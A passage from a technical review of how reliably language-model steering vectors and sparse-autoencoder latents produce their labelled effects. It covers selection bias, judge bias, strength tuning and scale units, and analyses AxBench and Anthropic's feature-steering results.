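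Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern and tried to explain it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that vectors are more reliable when the differences between the paired examples used to build them point in similar directions. That diagnostic doesn't apply directly to SAE latents, which don't come from example pairs. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of its prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. Extreme strengths moved the model's preferences on almost all of them, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

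Fan and colleagues tested written answers as well as preferences. Success rates ranged from 11 to 23 percent across three small models and two ways of building vectors. These rates are averages over all steering strengths, including many that were too weak or too strong, so they understate what a tuned strength would achieve. Prompts affected the result, though less than the choice of concept did. The team rejected AxBench's concepts, which come from SAE labels, because many were too specific to fit a wide range of prompts. A researcher demonstrating a latent with such a specific label has to find a prompt that suits it, and that prompt will often have a high baseline.

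In one experiment, even the direction of a vector's effect depended on the prompt. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a vector built to favour correct answers in Gemma 3. It boosted the correct answer more than the incorrect one when the model already gave the correct answer a higher probability, and did the reverse when the incorrect answer was likelier. This is hard to reconcile with Bigelow and colleagues' equation, which treats a vector's push as constant. However, they fitted the equation to averages over many inputs, so it may describe a typical prompt well but individual prompts badly.

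There is less evidence for SAE latents. In Khan and colleagues' pilot runs, refusal rates varied by only 3 to 4 points between phrasings of the prompts, but these were average rates for one behaviour, and the team had selected latents for their relevance to it. The remaining evidence consists of individual cases such as tennis. Adding a latent's direction to the activations is the same operation as adding a steering vector, so its effect should also depend on the prompt, though there is no good reason to expect the same failure rates.

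### The best of ten completions

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt, latent and strength can give a different completion every time. If a share *p* of completions shows the effect, the probability that at least one of *n* independent completions does so is

$$1 - (1-p)^n .$$

If steering succeeds with probability *p* = 0.15 on each completion, the chance of at least one success in *n* = 10 independent completions is 1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80. A researcher who generates ten completions and keeps the best will therefore have a printable example about four times in five, even though the effect fails 85 percent of the time.

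| Share of completions showing the effect | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 20 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 15% | 56% | 80% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The table applies to the unsteered model as well. Suppose the concept appears in 5 percent of completions without steering and 15 percent with it. One success from one attempt then favours a real effect by 3 to 1. If the researcher shows the best of ten, the chance of at least one success is 0.80 with steering and 0.40 without, so the ratio falls to 2 to 1. With the best of 50, it is less than 1.1 to 1. A fair comparison would print the best of 50 unsteered completions beside the best of 50 steered ones, and the two might be hard to tell apart.

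Changing the prompt between attempts raises the chance of finding a success. Suppose the effect appears in 30 percent of completions on half of all prompts and never on the rest, for an overall rate of 15 percent. Ten completions of one randomly chosen prompt have only a 49 percent chance of including a success, because the prompt may be one that never works. One completion on each of ten random prompts raises that chance to 80 percent. The more the effect varies between prompts, the more a researcher gains by switching prompts after a disappointing result.

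A fixed random seed, like the one in Ronge and colleagues' replication, makes outputs reproducible. It also prevents redrawing if the team fixes it before looking at any results, but it still gives only one draw per setting. Always taking the most likely token can make a small effect look large. If coffee and margarita are the only serious candidates and steering raises coffee from 49 to 51 percent, the printed answer changes from margarita to coffee.

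### Judges who know the label

Someone then has to decide whether a completion counts as a success. A person who reads "references to pigeons and airborne topics" before reading about the robin will look for flight and find it. Anyone writing a figure caption also knows the target concept in advance, as do most automated judges. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), for example, a Llama model receives the question, the target concept and the response, and classifies the response as normal, related to the concept or corrupted.

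Teams usually defend such judges by comparing them with human judges. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes such a check of AxBench's judge, and *MetaSteer* (2026) and *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) ran their own.

| Source | Human check | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, on AxBench | Five raters, 30 outputs each | Correlation 0.58 (0.57 between raters) |
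| *MetaSteer* | One rater, 50 outputs | Intraclass correlation about 0.70 |
| *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* | 432 outputs | Correlation 0.87 |
| Fan and colleagues | Three raters, 600 outputs | Cohen's kappa 0.83 |
| *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis* | Sample covering every concept | Accuracy 94% |

These statistics measure different things, so the rows can't be ranked, but they suggest that a language model can usually stand in for a human rater, at least on these tasks. AxBench's check pooled six steering methods and Fan and colleagues used only steering vectors, so neither gives a figure for SAE latents alone. Agreement also depends on how precise the concept is, and many SAE labels are broad. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, the correlation was 0.95 for the most specific concepts and about 0.83 for broader ones, which leave more room for interpretation.

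A model judge's agreement with human raters doesn't rule out a bias they share. If both know that the target is "airborne topics", they may agree that the robin passes. Hiding which outputs come from the steered model helps, but raters can still know what they are supposed to find. The raters in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) scored 1,200 continuations without knowing where each came from. They agreed sufficiently with the model judge on the presence of the concept and on fluency, but less well on whether the text followed the instruction, for which the judge often gave higher scores.

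Evidence that a visible label can change a judge's scores comes from another field. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, studied systems that decide whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. They showed three language models the evidence together with a system's verdict, then reversed the verdict without changing the evidence. The score moved by more than 2 points out of 10 in 53 to 99 percent of cases. Some movement is appropriate, since the judges were rating the verdict, and scores moved in both directions. But the same models separated matches from non-matches much better when they saw no verdict and had to decide for themselves. This is only an analogy for steering, where the effect could be tested directly by scoring the same steered outputs with and without the label visible.

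Automated scoring can also make a latent look weaker than it is. Khan and colleagues counted refusals with a keyword classifier that caught only 57.5 percent of them because it missed softly worded ones.

### Matching outputs to labels blind

In a blind test, the judge sees a steered output and a shuffled list of, say, five labels, one for the steered latent and four for others, and chooses the best fit. A judge who guesses has a 20 percent chance of being right each time. Over 20 outputs, that judge would average four correct matches and would get nine or more only about 1 percent of the time.

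The chance rate is 20 percent only if the prompt doesn't hint at the right label. If the other labels are coffee, tennis, regret and list-making, any judge will pick the pigeon label for the robin text. The same judge would pick it for the unsteered hummingbird text, so the real chance rate is close to 100 percent. A careful test corrects for this in two ways. It runs unsteered outputs through the same matching and reports that rate next to the steered one. It also uses wrong labels that suit the prompt equally well, such as "songbirds", "bird migration" and "North American wildlife", because unrelated labels only test whether the output is about roughly the right subject, not whether the specific label fits.

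*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) applied a version of this to pairs of SAE latents with opposite directions. The researchers gave Gemma 2 at least 400 tokens of ordinary text and let it continue. A second model then judged whether the continuation was more like the texts that activate one latent, more like those that activate the other, or unclear. They did this first without steering and then while steering towards each latent. Using example texts avoids relying on the label's wording, and the long passages make a harder test than a one-line prompt. Because "unclear" is an option, the chance rate isn't necessarily one half and has to be measured from the unsteered run.

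A judge can also work without any list. *Many Are My Names* (2026) steers SAE latents on four prompts, with three completions each, and asks the judge to find the single most coherent change from each prompt's own unsteered baseline. It asks for only one change because the judge in earlier versions tended to invent a separate effect for each group of outputs. One could check for this simply by giving the judge two sets of unsteered outputs, telling it that one set comes from a steered model, and counting how often it reports an effect.

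## How tuning the strength can make a label look right

Even with the latent, prompts and judge fixed, an experimenter can adjust the strength until the output looks right. Templeton and colleagues found that the strength needed for an interesting result varies between latents, and they typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum activation. So they chose the published strengths, such as 3× for the code error latent and 10× for the bridge latent, after seeing at least some outputs. Choosing the strength this way is reasonable for finding out what a latent can do, but it makes the result a weaker test of the label.

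### From no effect to broken text

As the steering strength rises, there is usually no visible change in the text at first, then the concept appears in readable text, and finally the text becomes incoherent, often repeating one word or phrase to the end.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, gave a mathematical account of this pattern. They proved their results for a simplified language model and checked them on eleven real ones, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They studied steering vectors and left SAE latents to future work.

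In the simplified model, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak as the steering strength grows and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the concept peak earlier than tokens related to it. Over some range of strengths, unrelated tokens are therefore becoming less likely while many different concept tokens are still becoming more likely, so the text can be both on topic and varied. Above that range, the few tokens that the vector boosts most dominate the output. The peaks also vary by prompt, so a strength that suits one prompt may be too weak or too strong for another.

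Their result for very large strengths covers SAE latents as well, because it holds for any direction added at every token position in a standard transformer. Each later layer normalises its input, so the amount it adds to the activations stays bounded however large the push. The pushed direction passes through to the end of the network and eventually swamps everything else. The final normalisation then removes its size and keeps only its direction:

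$$\text{token scores} \;\to\; W\,\mathrm{LN}(\pm d_i) \qquad \text{as } c \to \pm\infty .$$

LN is the normalisation, and *W* is the matrix that turns the last activation vector into a score for each token. The prompt no longer appears in the formula, so the model produces whatever words the direction promotes.

If a coffee latent's direction promotes coffee words, the most incoherent text may also contain the most coffee words. Taimeskhanov and colleagues wanted to measure only whether the concept was present, so they told their judge to accept any related word "even if it does not make sense". Under this rule, the success rate mostly followed an S-shaped curve, rising with steering strength and then levelling off, while the steered models became worse at predicting ordinary text.

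The judge was also too generous at low strengths. As a small Gemma model was steered more strongly towards "evil", the number of successes rose early, dipped and then rose again. The early successes were texts with words such as "cold" and "sad", and most no longer counted once the judge's instructions included examples of near misses. A lenient judge can therefore make the useful range of strengths look wider at both ends.

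### What "10" means

Because papers use different scales, the same number can describe a tiny push or an overwhelming one. Suppose a latent is inactive, its direction has unit length and its highest recorded activation is *M*. Clamping it to *k* times that maximum adds a vector of length *c* = *kM*. Compared with the length of the activation vector it is added to, the push is

$$r = \frac{c}{\lVert x \rVert} = \frac{kM}{\lVert x \rVert} .$$

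A paper may report *k*, *c* or *r*, and readers can convert between them only if they know *M* and ‖*x*‖. Louapre (2025) reports enough to do this in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude on Llama 3.1 8B with a latent for the Eiffel Tower. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) instead gives strengths in standard deviations, and Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) gives a "steering factor" without defining its unit.

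| Source | Unit of strength | What "10" means |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Multiple of the latent's maximum activation | Ten times the highest activation in the data |
| Ronge and colleagues | Multiple of the latent's direction | Ten times that direction's own length |
| Louapre | Multiple of the unit direction | About 2.1 times the latent's maximum, or roughly 60% of the activation norm |
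| Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen | Multiple of the unit direction | 0.6% of the activation norm on Qwen, 1.3% on Gemma, 29% on Llama |
| *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* | Standard deviations | Ten standard deviations |
| Anthropic | "Steering factor" | Not defined |

Louapre's latent had a maximum activation *M* of 4.77, so "10×" on Templeton and colleagues' scale would be a push of 47.7, about three times the length of the activation vector. He found that anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish, and he could not explain how Anthropic had used 5× to 10× without making Claude Sonnet incoherent. The larger model may tolerate stronger pushes, or *M* may have been a smaller fraction of ‖*x*‖ in Sonnet. In the second case, the two teams' pushes were more alike than the multipliers make them look.

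Expressing strength as a fraction of the activation norm helps, but the norm depends on which tokens one averages over. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average norm of 1,577 on Qwen's prompt tokens and about 840 on the tokens it generated. A strength of 1,000 is therefore 63 percent of the norm on prompt tokens and 119 percent of the norm on generated tokens.

### Twenty-nine latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

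Five months after publishing its steering demonstrations, Anthropic published a quantitative study, led by Esin Durmus, on the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The model is long out of date, but the study is still instructive about what a "usable" strength is. The team picked 29 latents related to social bias and politics and steered each at nine factors between −20 and 20, a range it describes as arbitrary.

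Two of the tests measured capability: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. Two others measured bias: BBQ, which scores nine kinds of social bias, and a set of questions about abortion and immigration. For all 29 latents, MMLU accuracy stayed reasonably stable at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range. PubMedQA results were similar. The team called this range the "sweet spot" and looked for bias effects inside it.

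Choosing the range by capability scores could not inflate the evidence for the labels, because those scores didn't depend on whether the labelled effect appeared. But preserved capability doesn't show that steering produced the labelled effect, because a factor of zero also preserves capability perfectly, as does a latent that has no effect on anything.

Between −5 and 5, some latents did what their labels suggest. The "pro-life" latent raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and the left-wing latent lowered it by 47. Others did not, such as a latent labelled for immigrants taking jobs from native workers, which changed the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points. The pro-life latent raised that share by 21.6 points.

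A demonstration limited to the expected topic wouldn't show a large side effect like this. The pro-life label could still be right, since a latent can steer as labelled and do other things too. With 29 latents and nine bias categories, there are 261 combinations on BBQ alone from which to pick striking examples, though the study's appendix shows the curves for the others.

Steering the latent labelled "gender bias awareness" over the same range of factors raised the gender bias score by 10 percent and the age bias score by 13 percent, though a reader might have expected awareness of bias to reduce it. Anthropic suggests that the model may have overemphasised gender in its answers, and notes that its automatic labels describe a topic but not necessarily the direction of the effect. If a label is compatible with both a rise and a fall, almost any change in the gender score would seem to confirm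 it.

The *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) shows one latent at three strengths on the prompt "I asked the nurse a question, and". With no steering, the model offers six continuations, some with "he" and some with "she". At strength 5, it gives one, with "she", and comments that nursing has historically been female-dominated. At strength 12, it rambles about women in elementary teaching and becomes ungrammatical. Printing only the output at 5 would make an excellent demonstration. A judge who checked only whether the text was about gender would also pass the output at 12.

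In May, Templeton and colleagues saw no evidence of a mismatch between the text that activates a latent and the latent's effects. In October, an Anthropic post reported "some evidence" that the text doesn't always predict the effects, and added that there was no inherent reason to expect the two to match.

### How the Eiffel Tower Llama got its strength

Louapre first adjusted the steering strength by hand on Neuronpedia. On the prompt "Who are you?", a strength of 8 made the model pretend to be a large metal structure, and 11 produced gibberish. On a request for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect, while 11 made the model clearly mention the Eiffel Tower. Neither strength worked on both prompts, but an experimenter could publish the first output at 8 and the second at 11, and readers would see only two successes.

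Louapre then ran a systematic sweep on 50 prompts. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and being fluent. Following AxBench, he combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any score is zero. An ordinary average would have selected the unsteered model, which doesn't mention the tower but gets nearly full marks on the other two criteria.

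Below 5, steering had almost no effect. Between 5 and 10, mentions of the tower increased while fluency and instruction following dropped abruptly. At higher strengths, the mentions declined and the text became strings such as "E E E E". This rise and fall differs from the S-shaped curve that Taimeskhanov and colleagues mostly found. The tokens this latent's direction promotes most include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage" but none about Paris, which may be one reason the mentions didn't keep increasing with strength.

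The best combined score, about 0.45, came at a strength of 8.5. Louapre rescored that setting on 400 other prompts and got 0.44, so luck in the choice of prompts had raised the original score very little. The unsteered model scored 1.67 when instructed to mention the tower.

The failure rate is also hard to see from the 0.44 average. Each score is 0, 1 or 2, so any answer without a zero has a harmonic mean of at least 1. For the average to be 0.44, at least 56 percent of the answers must have scored zero on at least one criterion, even at the best strength he found.

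Clamping the latent instead of adding its direction produced more mentions of the tower without harming fluency, although AxBench had found clamping less effective on Gemma. A lower temperature, which makes the choice of tokens less random, and a penalty on repeated words improved fluency. An experimenter can adjust each of these settings, as well as the strength, after seeing the output. Louapre also searched for the best strengths for two and then eight Eiffel Tower latents at once, but the gains were marginal. He regularly retested the leading candidate during that search in case its score was a lucky outlier.

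### The best of 14 strengths

Luck matters much more when a team uses only a few prompts. Suppose it tries 14 strengths on five prompts each, and the labelled effect appears 20 percent of the time at every strength. Tuning can achieve nothing here, because no strength is better than any other. Let *K*ⱼ be the number of successes at strength *j*, and *F*(*k*) the probability of *k* or fewer successes in five attempts. If all the results are independent, the expected success rate at the best-looking strength is

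$$\frac{1}{5}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{j} K_j\Bigr] = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=0}^{4}\bigl(1 - F(k)^{14}\bigr) \approx 0.53 .$$

Suppose an effect appears 20 percent of the time at every strength. A team that tested 14 strengths, with five samples at each, and reported only the best result would report a success rate of 53 percent on average. Any given strength has only a 6 percent chance of three or more successes out of five, but the chance that at least one of the 14 reaches that is 57 percent.

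Choosing a separate strength for each prompt is even worse. If a prompt has an independent 20 percent chance of working at each of the 14 strengths, the chance that it works at one or more of them is 1 − 0.8¹⁴, or about 96 percent. When the strength in a figure changes from prompt to prompt, the results may come from this kind of search.

In practice the results at different strengths are correlated, because teams usually run the same prompts at every strength, and a prompt that works at 8 will often work at 8.5. If every strength succeeded and failed on exactly the same prompts, all 14 would have the same score, and picking the highest would not raise the expected rate above 20 percent. If the 14 strengths behaved like four independent ones, the expected rate would be about 39 percent. Correlation reduces the inflation, but a team that has run only five prompts can't tell by how much.

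Using more prompts also helps. With 50 prompts per strength, as in Louapre's sweep, the expected best rate in this example would be about 30 percent even if all the results were independent.

Scoring the chosen strength on fresh prompts removes the inflation regardless of the correlation. In the example, the winning strength won because it was lucky on the first five prompts, so its expected rate on new ones is 20 percent. If some strengths really are better than others, they keep that advantage on fresh prompts. AxBench uses separate prompts for choosing the strength and for scoring it. But if a team dislikes the result and tries another strength, the fresh prompts become part of the tuning and no longer prevent the inflation.

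### One latent at five strengths

Testing on fresh prompts gives a fair estimate of the success rate at one strength but doesn't show what the latent does at others. To show this, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen propose a "steering grid". Its columns are strengths, positive and negative. Its rows are a single latent, several latents pushed together, and random directions that disturb the activations by the same amount. A typical demonstration fills in only one cell. They explored the grid most fully on Qwen3 1.7B and repeated the main tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

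One Qwen latent was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because the answers that activated it most tended to open with phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". While the latent was steered, the model answered eight questions about its identity, giving 12 answers per question at each strength.

| | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |
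| Answers flagged by a repetition detector | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Variety of words, relative to no steering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Answers with intact wording | 29% | 90% | 93% | 13% | 0% |

A researcher who tested only −1,000 would see the disclaimers vanish, as the label predicts. At +500, the label predicts that disclaimers will increase, or at least not decrease, but most disappear and the model describes itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the text that activates the latent, not the effect of its direction.

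The lower rows of the table weaken both results. At −1,000, the wording is intact in fewer than a third of the answers, so some disclaimers may be missing only because the text has broken down. At −500, where most answers are intact, the disclaimer rate falls by only 15 points. At +500, where the contemplative voice appears, only 12 of 96 answers are fully coherent.

The repetition detector missed nearly all of this. It flags an answer that is shorter than 20 characters, repeats one word six times in a row or has 21 identical characters in a row. It doesn't flag text that keeps repeating phrases, such as "I ponder on the nature of self-examination". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore also measured the share of distinct words in each answer and checked for repeated five-word sequences. They chose the cutoffs for "intact" by inspection and haven't compared them with human ratings. Louapre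 measured only the share of repeated three-word sequences, which had a correlation of −0.9 with his judge's fluency scores, so even a simple check can catch much of the damage.

Another common check measures how predictable the text is to the unsteered model. It can favour broken text, because repeated phrases are easier to predict than a coherent change of voice.

Gemma provides a cleaner example of a changed effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered a similar disclaimer latent to −200, and the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97 to 61 percent. The share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6 to 100 percent, while word variety stayed at 98 percent of normal. They describe the new voice as replacing the disclaimer, but the 61 percent of answers that kept a disclaimer also used the new voice. A test that only counted disclaimers would have given the label modest support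 and missed the larger change in voice.

The Qwen result also depends on which label is tested. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave the latent's four most activating answers to two fresh labellers, both copies of Claude Opus 4.7. Both described introspective reflection on personal thoughts and growth, and neither proposed "AI self-disclaimer". Their description fits the contemplative voice at +500 fairly well, so under that label the same output would have counted as a success apart from its poor coherence. The contradiction may therefore show that the original label summarised the activating text poorly, which is a different fault from a mismatch between what activates a latent and what it does.

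### Matched random directions

A strong push in any direction can disturb a model, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared latents with random directions. In the main comparison, they pushed three Qwen latents together at −500: the disclaimer latent, one labelled for philosophy of mind and one for wonder. Pushing any one of them to −500 left recipes and tyre-changing instructions readable, but pushing all three produced texts such as "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY", with the layout of a recipe and invented codes in place of content.

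They then pushed 50 random directions to −1,000, which changed the length and angle of the activation vectors by nearly the same amount. Their detector for invented codes flagged 7 of 72 outputs from the three latents and 6 of 2,400 from the random directions. It flagged none of the 360 outputs from five other sets of three latents, which were matched for size and for how close to perpendicular their directions were.

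The contrast is large, but the detector is biased towards finding it because one of its patterns, the invented unit "Vc." followed by a number, appears in the soup recipe itself. The general repetition detector flagged 4.2 percent of the outputs from the three latents and 8.5 percent of those from random directions. There is good evidence that these three latents cause an unusual kind of damage, but not that they cause more damage overall.

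On recipes and other practical prompts, the general detector flagged 58 percent of Gemma's outputs when three latents were at +200, against 1.7 percent for matched random directions. There was no such excess at −200. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen say openly that they use the sweep to find which sign matters. For Llama, they predicted that the effect would appear on the positive side, but it appeared on both. Because they report both signs, readers can see that the sign was chosen after the sweep, which would not be visible if they had reported only Gemma's result at +200.

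The controls also show that comparing latents at the same strength can mislead, because adding three directions together makes a steering vector nearly twice as long as one alone. At +500, the three Qwen latents together put philosophical vocabulary into 89 percent of answers to practical prompts, while the philosophy latent alone put it into none. When the philosophy latent was raised to +1,000, it caused about as much disturbance as the three had at +500, and the figure rose to 56 percent.

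### A preregistered screen of 50 latents

For a later version of their May 2026 paper, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested how common such changes of effect are. They took the 50 latents that best distinguished Qwen's introspective answers from its practical ones, and generated 12,000 outputs at five steering strengths. They set the criteria on 23 July 2026, before the run. A latent counted as changing effect if words typical of its activating text became at least 30 percentage points less common than at their peak, while fewer than 10 percent of outputs were flagged as broken and the text remained fairly predictable to the unsteered model.

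The rule picked out one latent, but its steered outputs were junk, such as ", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings" over and over. With a stricter check for broken text, none of the 50 passed.

This null result doesn't show that changes of effect are rare, because the rule could not detect the example that prompted it. With the disclaimer latent at +500, its typical words became more common, not less, and the text was far too surprising to pass the predictability check. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also point out that Qwen's text was already degrading at the strengths where its voice began to change, which left little coherent text to search for a new effect. They don't estimate how common such changes are.

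They also ranked outputs after the fact by a different measure, how far their vocabulary had shifted. Two model judges, instructed to reject by default, classified all ten of the most shifted cases as degeneration. The disclaimer latent at +500 ranked second, so these cases appear to include the paper's own Qwen example.

The screen also doesn't measure how often labels are right. It classed 38 of the 50 latents as "monotonic or flat", which includes both latents whose effect grows steadily with strength and latents with no visible effect.

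## How many latents steer as their labels say

The share of latents that steer as their labels say depends on which latents a study counts and how it defines success. In Anthropic's largest dictionary, for example, only about 12 million of the 34 million latents are ever active. If 80 percent of the active latents steered as labelled, the rate for the whole dictionary would be about 28 percent.

Published studies sample latents from different populations. For their benchmark, AxBench, Wu and colleagues sampled latents that already had labels, and Jørgensen and Hansen later did the same on a smaller scale. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, drew 1,000 latents at random from one layer, but steered only those whose labels passed two checks on activating text. Khan and colleagues kept only latents that respond to harmful requests. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse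 Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, left out latents that almost never or almost always activate.

The rate also depends on the model, the layer, the source of the labels, the rule for choosing the steering strength, and the pass mark. In one Gemma model, Khan and colleagues found that 3 percent of the latents they tested missed the pass mark at layer 20 and 46 percent at layer 36. In another setting, raising the pass mark from 5 to 20 percentage points increased the share of misses from 3 to 30 percent for the same latents and outputs.

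| Study | Latents | Model and layer | Label source | Strength | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 500 labelled latents per setting | Gemma 2 2B (10, 20) and 9B (20, 31) | Neuronpedia | Best of 14 per latent, retested on new prompts | Concept, instruction and fluency, 0 to 2 | Mean 0.165 |
| Puri and colleagues | 1,000 at random, steered only if the label passed two checks | Gemma 2 2B (20) | Neuronpedia and their own | Best of seven, no retest | Largest rise in texts with the concept, 0 to 1 | Mean about 0.17 |
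| Jørgensen and Hansen | 100 labelled latents at random | Gemma 2 9B (17, 32) | Neuronpedia | Best of 20 per latent, cross-validated | As in AxBench | Plotted averages only |
| Khan and colleagues | 75 to 300 per setting, after two filters | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, nine settings | Labels not tested | Lowest of eight that works | Refusals up by 10 points | 0 to 46% missed |
| Duan | 300 per setting, excluding extremes of activity | GPT-2 small (8), Pythia-70M (4), Gemma 2 2B (12), Llama 3.1 8B (16) | Labels not tested | One fixed value | Consistency and side effects | No pass mark |

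None of these studies reports what share of latents passed a stated test of whether they steer as labeled. AxBench comes closest, and two of its published figures together give a rough rate for one layer.

### What AxBench measured

AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, compares methods for making a model's answers include a given concept. The concepts are the labels of SAE latents, so the SAE results also test those labels. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labels for each of four SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. The labels came from Neuronpedia, and GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini had written most of them.

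For each latent, they drew ten everyday instructions from a standard set, and the model answered each one at 14 strengths. GPT-4o mini gave every answer the three scores that Louapre later adopted, each 0, 1 or 2, for the concept (*c*), the instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*). The overall score is their harmonic mean,

$$s = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. Five of the instructions served to choose the best strength for that latent, and the other five gave the final score. Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as applying one strength to all latents, but Wu and colleagues state that they chose it separately for every concept.

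| Method | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A prompt tells the model to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning of a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Adds one direction, trained on examples of the concept | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Adds one direction, averaged from the same examples | 0.239 |
| SAE latent | Adds the direction of the latent with that label | 0.165 |
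| SAE latent, reselected | Adds the direction of the latent that best detects the concept | 0.157 |
| SAE latent, clamped | Clamps the labelled latent instead of adding its direction | 0.088 |

ReFT-r1's result helps explain the low SAE score. Like SAE steering, ReFT-r1 adds a single direction at a single layer, but it scored more than three times as high. A suitable direction for many of these concepts therefore existed at that layer, and the labelled latent usually wasn't it. ReFT-r1 was trained on only 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

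Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor SAE result to Neuronpedia's automatic labels, which they say tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Their data support this. They measured how well each latent's activation separates passages that contain the labelled concept from passages that don't, and the latents averaged only 0.695, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

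Searching the whole dictionary for the latent that best detected each concept raised the detection score to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157. If the only problem had been labels attached to the wrong latents, this search should have improved steering.

Another possible explanation, a mismatch between SAE and model, probably accounts for little. Wu and colleagues steered the smaller instruction-tuned Gemma with SAEs trained on its base model, but the larger Gemma's SAEs were trained on the instruction-tuned version and scored about the same.

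### From an average score to a share of latents

An average of 0.165 out of 2 means that between 8 and 17 percent of answers were acceptable, in the sense that they avoided a zero on all three criteria. As with Louapre's average, acceptable answers score between 1 and 2, so the figure can't be read as a failure rate of about 92 percent. It also doesn't determine how the acceptable answers are distributed across latents. The same average would result if 8 percent of latents worked perfectly on all five test instructions and the rest never worked, or if 83 percent of latents each gave one barely acceptable answer in five.

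The benchmark's win rates narrow this down. For each method, Wu and colleagues report the share of concepts on which it scored higher than the SAE latent, counting a tie as half a win. One method, a supervised steering vector, averaged only 0.001 at layer 20 of the smaller Gemma. Even one acceptable answer in five would give a concept an average of at least 0.2, so the vector must have scored zero on all five answers for more than 99 percent of the concepts.

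Its win rate against SAE latents was nonetheless 32 percent. A method that scores zero can't win outright, so nearly all of this must come from ties, and it can tie only with a latent that also scored zero. If *z* is the share of SAE latents with no acceptable answer at all, then

$$0.32 \approx \frac{z}{2}, \qquad z \approx 0.64 .$$

*z* is between 62 and 64 percent, allowing for the few concepts on which the vector didn't score zero. So 36 to 38 percent of the labelled latents at this layer produced at least one acceptable answer in five.

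In this setting, 36 percent of SAE latents produced an acceptable answer for at least one of the five instructions, but at most 20 percent did so for three or more. That limit follows from the latents' average of 0.151, which allows at most 0.76 acceptable answers per latent. Counting one answer for each of the 36 percent leaves at most 0.40 per latent, and each of those latents needs two more answers to reach three.

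By the same calculation, between 59 and 68 percent of latents at layer 31 of the larger Gemma had no acceptable answer. In the other two settings, the method gives only an upper limit because the steering vector succeeded too often.

These rates could be misleading, partly because the test is hard even for a method that works. Prompting averaged 0.731 in the first of these settings, so at least 27 percent of its answers also had a zero. Some labels are probably hard to work into an answer, such as a label about code syntax when the question asks for travel advice.

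The judge also missed some successes. Jørgensen and Hansen give several examples from their own use of the AxBench judge. A latent for "cavalry" made the model explain the ambiguous sentence "The chicken is ready to eat" by talking about a hungry horse, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. Another, for "spain", put a Spanish comment into a block of code and also got 0. Jørgensen and Hansen chose these examples to show the problem, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common it is.

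The benchmark could also overcount the latents that steer as their labels say. Its table of scores has no row for the unsteered model, so some of the acceptable answers may have contained the concept even without steering. If a label is broad enough, very weak steering could pass.

### Testing labels against effects

Researchers had doubts about automatic labels before anyone used them to steer SAE latents. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write labels for about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the labels of 300 neurons, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 (the top 0.6 percent) whose labels had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's evaluation.

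Even these labels often failed to match the activating text. Neurons activated on 64 percent of the phrases that fitted their labels, and only half of the phrases that activated them fitted the labels. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, did not activate on "Thursday". The high scores had come from a weak test that used five texts with the strongest activations and five random ones. If a neuron responded only to "2000" but was labelled "years 2000 and 2001", the label would usually get a perfect score, because random texts seldom mention 2001.

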